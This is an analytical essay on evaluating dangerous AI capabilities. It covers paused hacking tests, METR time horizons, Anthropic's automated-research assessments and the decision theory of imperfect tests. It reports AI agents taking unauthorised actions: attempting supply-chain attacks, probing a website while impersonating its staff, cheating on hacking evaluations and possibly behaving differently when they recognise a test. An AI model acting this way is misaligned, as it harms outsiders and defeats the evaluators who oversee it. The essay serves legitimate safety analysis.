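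Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after disclosing three incidents of its own, and briefly paused its internal tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic has since resumed the outside tests under new requirements, as Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports.

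The danger a test poses is a better reason to limit it than doubts about its validity. An evaluator who doubts a test's validity can still run it and draw a more modest conclusion, which mainly takes time and money. But if a test endangers outsiders, interpreting the score carefully doesn't protect them, and they never agreed to take part.

But the argument that testing is itself hazardous applies to a small group of tests. The summer's incidents involved capable agents with reduced safeguards that had internet access or could get it. A developer can't cite them as a reason to drop a set of multiple-choice questions. It also can't claim that a model is too dangerous to test and then report that the model's risk is low. If it can't run a test safely, it should assume that the model has the ability being tested and protect the model accordingly.

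Cancelling a test doesn't remove the danger. The developer may be using the same model internally with access to real systems, and AISI warned that capable agents could cause harm when used internally as well as through public misuse. Without the test, the developer would know less about what its agents might do on those systems.

Evaluators have to give up some realism. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate what they could do. But Irregular also traced most of the problems it found to its controls on that access. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot and should not reproduce real systems perfectly, and that evaluators should disclose what they left out.

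Better containment can also make a score more accurate, because it blocks some ways of cheating. AISI reported in July that it found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

For some questions, evaluators can avoid using real systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which other AI models simulated everything the agent did and saw, so that it could not affect anyone. The agent attempted unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This method can show what a model tries to do, but it is less suited to testing whether the attack would have worked. AISI published the results three days before it announced that most of its testing had resumed, so its pause on the riskiest tests had not stopped it from studying the behaviour that led to the pause.

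AISI's pause is a good standard for judging other pauses because it covered only the riskiest tests, depended on named repairs and lasted about two months. By contrast, according to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI noticed related behaviour weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, fixed the immediate faults and resumed training, but the behaviour returned within days.

The hazard remains. In October 2026, agents in a test run by another evaluator, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that they reached no private data. A developer may therefore have good reason to pause a test again. If it does, it should say which test it has stopped, what it will fix before restarting, and what safeguards it will apply to the model in the meantime.

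## Checking tests of autonomy and automated AI research

Safety frameworks cover autonomous work mainly because automating AI research could speed up everything else. If models did most of a developer's research, the developer might build stronger models faster than people could check them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in control.

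As in a hacking test, the model works on a computer and a program can often mark the result. But research projects take weeks or months, and evaluators struggle to write tasks that long, measure how long people take to do them, and mark the results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of autonomy. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

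According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) The model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt. Staff check for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

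METR then fits a logistic curve, which describes how the model's chance of success p falls as the human time t increases:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The number β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length, and α is higher for more capable models. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. Its chance of success is about 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. A developer could correctly report either two hours or 24 minutes as the model's time horizon, so a reader has to check which success rate the figure is based on.

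A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the estimates became so uncertain in 2026

The curve gives a precise estimate only if the suite contains many tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This temporarily narrowed the confidence intervals.

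Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and its time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the task suite was nearly saturated. It had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left few failures for estimating the limit of its ability.

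The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 3.6 doublings. METR's chart had shown time horizons doubling roughly every four months, so the interval covers more than a year of progress. A developer could not cite the 12-hour estimate as evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do a week's work, because the top of the interval, 66 hours, is more than a working week.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Above that level, the suite could show that a model's time horizon was long but could not reliably measure its length.

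METR published new results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

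The results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks matter for automated research, where someone has to decide which questions are worth studying and whether an argument holds up. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, has produced large gains in programming and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to work whose value takes months to become clear.

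### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work because they are self-contained, come with complete instructions, and make success easy to define. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Clean tasks therefore make models look more capable than they are, which is a reason to doubt high scores but not low ones.

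The gap between tests and real work can be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios don't measure an error in METR's own results, because they compare extrapolations with figures for different tasks, but they are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what a model can do in an office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its capability index.

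The sample is also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. The narrow sample is less of a problem for AI research than for medicine or law, because so much AI research is programming. But a developer can't use the sample to draw conclusions about automated biology research.

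The human times are uncertain too. METR could not get valid measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). These estimates are more common among the long tasks, which now matter most. If the experts overestimated all of those times by a factor of two, the strongest models' time horizons would appear about twice as long as they should. Even the measured times are probably too long, because the hired professionals didn't know the project as an employee would.

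A deeper objection is that the ratio between two models' time horizons doesn't show how much more capable one is, though the longer horizon still indicates the more capable model. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

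Their correction matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4 and hardly changes the results for the strongest ones. They don't dispute the exponential growth on the chart. Their warning about the future is more important for safety decisions, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time people need once tasks take them weeks.

Cotra, who works at METR, notes that a team can divide a month-long project into parts, though several people couldn't usefully split an hour of debugging. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, models that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to finish projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. To the extent it works, an 80-hour horizon would understate what a group of models could do.

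### When a staff survey replaced the tests

When Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate entry-level AI research, the model had already saturated most of the company's autonomy evaluations. In its risk report that month, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey in detail, partly using material that Anthropic did not publish.

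The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1%, so even a unanimous answer from all 16 people could not show that the risk was very low.

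Five of the 16 staff at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In METR's more accurate version, 15 people put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not answer.

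Following up on only the worrying answers biases the result even if nobody applies pressure. People may have misread the question in either direction, but Anthropic would have discovered only the mistakes that made the model look dangerous. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

The survey's wording also favoured reassuring answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the safety level at stake, and its introduction told staff that the survey was a main input on ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing a minor issue, but it adds to the pressure towards reassuring results that Karnofsky described.

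The sample was also small. If the 16 had been a random sample of research staff, five initial dissenters would be consistent with anywhere from about 11% to 59% of the whole staff disagreeing. A larger survey would narrow that range but would not make each person's judgement more accurate. METR's earlier randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

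METR also criticised the argument around the survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for automated research in other fields without justifying this, and had assumed that risk would stay low until models could fully automate research. METR pointed out that models might do all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, which could still speed up progress enormously.

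METR found the evidence in the report inadequate but thought the report was probably right that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It based this judgement on its own test results and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field.

Months of uneventful public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but no developer, including Anthropic, has such evidence when it decides whether to release a new model. The agreement therefore does little to support using surveys for that decision. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%". It also wanted Anthropic to report earlier signs of acceleration alongside the survey opinions.

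### What METR found inside Anthropic

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. The version it kept private was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

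METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low, this time from its models as of 15 July. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could see the private figures because Anthropic had given it unusual access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

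METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
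| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

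METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

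Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

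On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers acceleration that the company observes or expects. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". No single test had determined whether the threshold was met. The AECI data, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, could not have distinguished a speed-up just below two from one just above it. Because the threshold includes expected acceleration, Anthropic could act before anyone had measured the speed-up precisely.

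### Pretraining loss and capability indices

If individual tests keep saturating, developers could track a broader measure instead. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published one such measure, the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

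Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 40% probability would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Loss has no pass mark, and a model can't saturate it as easily as it can saturate a set of tasks. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

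As a limit on dangerous capability, though, it has a serious gap. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss takes no account of what a model gains from it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, reproduces the comparison:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
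| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but differed by 15.5 points on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

Kaplan also objected that a company could change its training or the format of the test text to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, and that a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the trends. Kaplan would therefore track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

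Different measures of AI progress show different trends. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. That doesn't mean capability has grown seven times faster, because a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability. Two general capability indices, one from Epoch AI and one used by METR, showed no such break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work on a problem.

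An index includes the gains from reinforcement learning, but it has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. If most of them consist of clean, checkable tasks, the index mostly measures performance on such tasks. Its points also have no meaning outside the scale. A score of 149 is higher than 137, but neither score shows whether a model can run a research project.

### What each kind of evidence can rule out

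| Evidence | What a reassuring result can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A time horizon well below the longest tasks in the suite, with good elicitation | That the model can reliably do long software projects alone | Help for people who divide up the work |
| A time horizon near or above the suite's limit | Very little | How much longer a task the model could complete |
| Failure on judgment tasks | That the model can fully replace a researcher, if the job needs those skills | A large speed-up with people making the judgments |
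| A survey like Anthropic's | That most respondents thought the threshold more likely than not to be met | Any probability below 50%, and errors shared by the staff |
| Internal data on the rate of progress | A very large speed-up that has already happened | A speed-up near the threshold, or one still to come |
| Pretraining loss | Large gains from pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning |
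| A capability index | That the model is far ahead of one already judged safe | Whether either has a particular dangerous skill |

A developer can fairly cite the weak results on judgment as the best current evidence against full automation, but they are much weaker evidence against a dangerous acceleration. Suppose that choosing a direction and judging results takes a fifth of the time on a research project, and that models reduce the other four-fifths to almost nothing. The project would finish about five times as fast, even though the models contributed no judgment.

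## Deciding whether a flawed evaluation is still worth running

Every kind of test examined so far has faults, so developers usually have to choose between using an imperfect test and deciding without one. Doctors face the same choice with diagnostic tests, and their rule for making it applies to AI models with little change.

### When a result can change the decision

A doctor who suspects a disease can treat it, leave it alone or test first. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that testing is the best choice only in a middle range of probabilities. If the disease is very unlikely, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is very likely, the doctor should treat without testing. A book from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test for a patient who probably has the disease. An abnormal result would put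 the probability at 98% and a normal one at 76%. A doctor who treats anyone above 50% would treat this patient after either result, so the test has no value for that decision.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a similar result for companies that monitor AI agents already in use. If a company can't adjust its repairs in response to what an evaluation finds, its expected loss from failures is the same with or without the evaluation, so the money spent on evaluating is wasted. A company therefore can't judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget. Zhang and Esposito studied an agent that interviews job applicants. Reviewers scored 14 batches of interviews between March and August 2026, but the company logged only three changes to the agent's behaviour in that time.

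*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends settling which decisions depend on an evaluation before building it. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the decision is usually whether to add safeguards. A reader can check this afterwards by asking what the developer would have done after each possible result.

### A worked example

Suppose that safeguards carry a loss of 1 unit and remove the harm completely, while releasing a dangerous model without them carries a loss of 10. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards has an expected loss of 10p, so safeguards are the better default only when p is above 10%.

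The developer can also run a test that catches a share d of dangerous models but wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, and apply safeguards only to the models it flags. Its expected cost is then the cost of safeguards on flagged models plus the harm from dangerous models that it missed:

expected cost with the test = p × d × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2 × 1 + p × (1 − d) × 10

If 20% of such models are dangerous, the best default is to use safeguards, which cost 1. With a test that catches a fraction d of dangerous models, the expected cost is 0.2d + 0.16 + 2(1 − d), or 2.16 − 1.8d. The test adds value only if this is below 1, which requires d to be greater than 1.16 ÷ 1.8, or about 64%.

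If 5% of models are dangerous, the best choice without the test is unguarded release, with an expected loss of 0.5. With the test, the expected loss is 0.05d + 0.19 + 0.5(1 − d), or 0.69 − 0.45d, where d is the share of dangerous models the test catches. This is below 0.5 only if d is greater than 0.19 ÷ 0.45, so the test reduces the expected loss only if it catches more than about 42% of dangerous models.

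The test has to meet a higher standard in the 20% case because it can only remove safeguards that the model would otherwise have had, and each dangerous model it misses loses them. In the 5% case, the test can only add safeguards. A dangerous model that it misses would have been released without them anyway, so the test only has to catch enough dangerous models to justify its false alarms.

Both figures are the detection rates at which a result moves the probability of danger to 10%. If a test catches 64% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the probability from 20% to 10%. If it catches 42%, a flag raises the probability from 5% to 10%.

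### How the answer changes with the inputs

The table shows how many dangerous models the test must catch if one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | If 20% of models are dangerous | If 5% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 42% |
| The test wrongly flags 5% of safe models | 58% | 11% |
| An unguarded dangerous release costs 100 | 97% | 85% (safeguards become the default) |
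| Safeguards remove only 80% of the harm | 54% | 54% |
| Running the test costs 0.05 | 67% | 53% |

False alarms matter most when the developer would otherwise release without safeguards. In that case, a test that almost never flags a safe model is worth running even if it misses most dangerous ones. A hacking range produces few false alarms, because a model that breaks into a realistic network has shown that it can do so.

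When the possible harm is greater, safeguards become the default at a lower probability of danger, and few tests are good enough to justify removing them. The drawbacks of running a test matter most when danger is unlikely, because there is then less to gain from testing. These drawbacks can include danger to outsiders, as they did in some hacking tests.

A better test is also useful over a wider range of prior probabilities that the model is dangerous. With the original costs, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models helps when that probability is between about 3% and 31%, while one that catches 40% helps only between about 5% and 13%. Outside a test's range, the developer should make the same decision whatever the result.

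The example assumes the test gives a yes or a no, but most evaluations give a score. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan shows that this simplification leads doctors to test too little, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Suppose that, at one cut-off, an AI evaluation catches 60% of dangerous models and flags 20% of safe ones. If 20% of models are dangerous, the test falls short of the 64% it would need to catch. At a stricter cut-off, it might catch 90% and flag half the safe models, which would reduce the expected cost from 1 to 0.78. A developer that considered only the first cut-off would therefore drop a useful test.

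This calculation needs the test's detection rate, which almost no laboratories report, according to Kaur (2026). Kaur's paper, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends estimating the rate by running the test on a model known to have the ability, and laboratories often have such models. The estimate will be too high if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate because that requires a model known to be safe.

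### When a developer can drop a poor test

Dropping a poor test is easiest to defend if the developer will keep the safeguards on regardless, because no result would change that decision. Anthropic was close to this position when it applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without first establishing that the model needed them. But such a developer still needs tests to find out whether its safeguards are strong enough and whether the model is approaching the next, more dangerous level.

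The argument for skipping a flawed evaluation is weakest when a model is released without safeguards. In the 5% case, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models would reduce the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.33. Skipping the test gives up both that reduction and a result that could have led the developer to add safeguards.

Some developers might release a model without safeguards even if it had a 20% chance of being dangerous, for an expected loss of 2. Almost any test would improve on that. Even applying safeguards to a random fifth of models would lower the expected loss to 1.8, because the default is so poor. Releasing without safeguards is a bigger mistake than any flaw in the test, and a developer can't justify it by pointing to those flaws.

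### Early warning, trends and public knowledge

The example covers one decision about one model. A result that changes nothing today may still help a developer prepare for a later model, since safeguards take months to build.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a formal model of how testing keeps up with increasingly dangerous systems. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and estimate a system's danger from the highest level at which a test detects it. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, r, which is higher where there are more or better tests. The chance of missing the crossing of a threshold altogether is:

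chance of missing the crossing = e^(−total of r × length of each part of the scale above the threshold)

Suppose the threshold is at 5 and models eventually reach 10. With weak tests, where r is 0.5 throughout, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If evaluators cut back testing above level 6, so that r falls to 0.1, the chance rises to e^(−0.5 − 0.4), or about 41%. These values match the results Bova and colleagues report, just under 10% and about 40%. Tests four times as sensitive, cut back at the same point, would also miss the crossing about 9% of the time. In this model, weak tests that continue past the threshold do about as well as much better ones that are cut back soon after it.

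These figures illustrate how detection rates combine and don't describe any real set of tests. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet work out the detection rates of existing evaluations. They also assume that tests never produce false alarms, which makes additional testing look better than it would be in practice.

Their model also assumes that danger rises along one scale, so tests can detect milder abilities before severe ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can rely on this. The warning sign and the dangerous ability may both appear between one test and the next, or they may appear at the same time because the same improvement produced them. Even frequent testing may then give no warning. This objection limits how much developers can rely on early warning, but the warnings that do appear can still be useful.

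Trends are informative only if the measurement stays the same. In a study by Zhang and Esposito, a stricter reviewer joined partway through, and the raw scores seemed to stop improving. After Zhang and Esposito corrected for differences between reviewers, they found that the agent had improved by about half a standard deviation. A developer that keeps changing its tests can likewise mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

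Published results also help people outside the company. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can give governments and developers shared evidence for debates about regulation and the pace of development, and help society prepare for misuse. A developer that considers only its own release decision will therefore undervalue a test.

### False reassurance

A poor test can do more harm than no test. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous and that the test in the worked example catches only 40% of them. A developer that removes safeguards from every model with a clean result has an expected loss of 1.44, compared with 1 if it skips the test and keeps safeguards on every model. A clean result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 16%, which is still too high for release without safeguards.

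Evaluations can miss much of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of security flaws of a common type. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators may fail to think of an important danger and never test for it.

A precise score can make a weak judgement look scientific. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* warns that evaluations may end up "laundering vibes into credible-sounding headline numbers", because each arbitrary design choice gives evaluators another way to reach the result they prefer. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* documents that companies have already claimed their models are safe based on results that don't show it.

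Evaluations can also reassure people outside the company. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that each alarming result without consequences gets people used to ignoring the next one. Supporters of regulation will treat a result as proof of danger, while opponents will reply that the evaluators prompted the model to misbehave. If the model is released and no disaster follows, opponents can cite that to discount later warnings. Leicht therefore thinks that wider use of evaluations might make matters worse under current policies.

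*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, suggests that AI evaluation should perhaps stop altogether. It argues that evaluations leave the public to show that a model is dangerous, when companies should have to show that their research is safe. It also says that evaluators depend on companies for access to models and that, to its author's knowledge, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to delay or restrict a model. A commenter on the post says that telling non-experts a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may make them complacent.

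These arguments show that a developer shouldn't remove a precaution because of a clean result unless the test is good enough, but they don't show that nobody should run the test. A developer can decide in advance that a flag can justify adding safeguards but a clean result can't justify removing them. In the example, keeping safeguards on every model limits the cost to 1 plus the cost of the test, however many dangerous models the test misses. Barnett and Thiergart similarly recommend that evaluations continue, but not as the main basis for policy, and that developers set limits much lower than they would if the tests were reliable.

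Developers can also state how little a clean result establishes. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful output to 520 independent prompts, the rate of harmful outputs on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. But a model that produces a harmful output once in 10,000 prompts would pass the same test about 95% of the time, so a clean result is useful evidence about common failures and almost no evidence about failures that rare.

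The worry about public complacency is harder to answer because a developer can't control how others interpret its results. Leicht's own remedy is to attach a clear recommendation to each evaluation, ranging from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it at all. Ending the tests might not make people more alert, since the public would then see no alarming scores and have only the company's word.

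The ControlAI adviser's point about outside compulsion also leaves out decisions companies made themselves. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview because of the capabilities it found in the model. Commenters on the post add that evaluators helped get existing AI laws passed, and that legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists. The adviser also has a stake in this argument, because the post recommends that funders support ControlAI instead.

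A developer can't use the ControlAI post's criticism of evaluations to justify releasing a model with less caution. The post calls for companies to prove that their work is safe before they continue, and for a ban on superintelligence, so releasing an untested model would be the opposite of what it recommends.

### Staff time and diverted effort

Evaluations take up time that specialists could spend on safeguards. Karnofsky warns in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that complying with a policy can divert safety staff from more important work.

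Dropping a test to improve safeguards can be the better choice. Suppose that safeguards remove 80% of the harm and that 20% of models are dangerous. Applying the safeguards to every model then gives an expected loss of 1.40. A test that catches 60% of dangerous models would reduce this to 1.32. If the same staff could instead improve the safeguards until they removed 90% of the harm, the loss would fall to 1.20, so they should work on the safeguards. But a test that caught 80% of dangerous models would be a better use of their time, because it would reduce the loss to 1.04.

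This defence requires the developer to show that the time really went into safeguards. It does nothing for a model released without any.

Extra tests also make the overall results harder to interpret. For this reason, *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI products, recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in a decision. If a developer runs ten independent tests that each wrongly flag 20% of safe models, the chance that at least one flags a given safe model is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The developer must then either apply safeguards to nearly every model or choose which warnings to believe, and wishful thinking can influence that choice.

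The remedy is to remove tests that have no role. *From More to Better* allows for evaluations that help engineers fix a weakness without deciding a launch, and for others that can block a launch because the failure they test for would be rare but damaging. Dangerous-capability evaluations are usually the second kind, so they should be among the last removed.

Testing less often is another way to save time. Zhang and Esposito show that, when sampling error is small, the best interval between evaluations grows with the square root of their cost and shrinks with the square root of how fast the system changes. An evaluation should run half as often if it costs four times as much, and twice as often if the system's performance drifts four times as fast. The formula is for gradual drift in an agent already in use, so a developer can't use it to schedule tests around the release of a much stronger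 model. But it does show why an expensive test may still be worth running less often.

### Pressure to pass

When failing a test would have burdensome consequences, staff have a reason to find that the model passed, as Karnofsky reported from inside Anthropic. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to good testing. A team facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then use its remaining effort to justify the dismissal, perhaps with new tests designed for that purpose. The published estimate of danger can then be less accurate than the first result.

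In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart expected that when an evaluation signalled danger, companies would face pressure to argue that the science was too immature to justify slowing down. They propose that developers commit to a conservative limit before testing and keep to it until they can make a principled case that the model is safe.

Pressure to pass a dangerous-capability evaluation is a poor reason to drop it. Someone would still have to decide whether the model is dangerous, and saying so would hurt the developer just as much. That person would have less evidence, and outsiders would have less to check. When a score is on record, a team that wants to dismiss it at least has to explain why. The pressure is a good reason to change who interprets the result or what follows from it.

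### Doubt that counts in only one direction

A developer could decline to add safeguards after a high score by saying that its tests are too weak to show danger. It could then drop the tests and decline again because it has no evidence of danger. Under this reasoning, the developer would add no safeguards whether or not it ran the tests, so the evidence would play no part in the decision.

The result of an uninformative test should not change what the developer believes. If the developer thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, rejecting the test leaves that estimate at 20%, and safeguards remain the better choice. Doubts about a test weaken any conclusion the developer would have drawn from it, including that the model is safe.

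Kaur's formula shows how much evidence is missing. To justify an unguarded release, a clean result must multiply the odds of danger by no more than:

1 ÷ (loss ratio × prior odds)

The loss ratio compares the loss from missing a dangerous model with the loss from an unnecessary precaution. In the example it is 9 to 1, because leaving a dangerous model unguarded adds 9 units of loss compared with protecting it, and needless safeguards add 1. A 20% probability that the model is dangerous gives prior odds of 0.25. To meet the standard, the test result must lower those odds to 1/9 or less, which means multiplying them by about 0.44 or less. Without a test, the odds stay the same, so the developer has not met the standard.

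Kaur accepts the main criticisms of safety benchmarks but rejects the conclusion that they are almost worthless. The same benchmark can give strong evidence about common harms and almost none about very rare ones.

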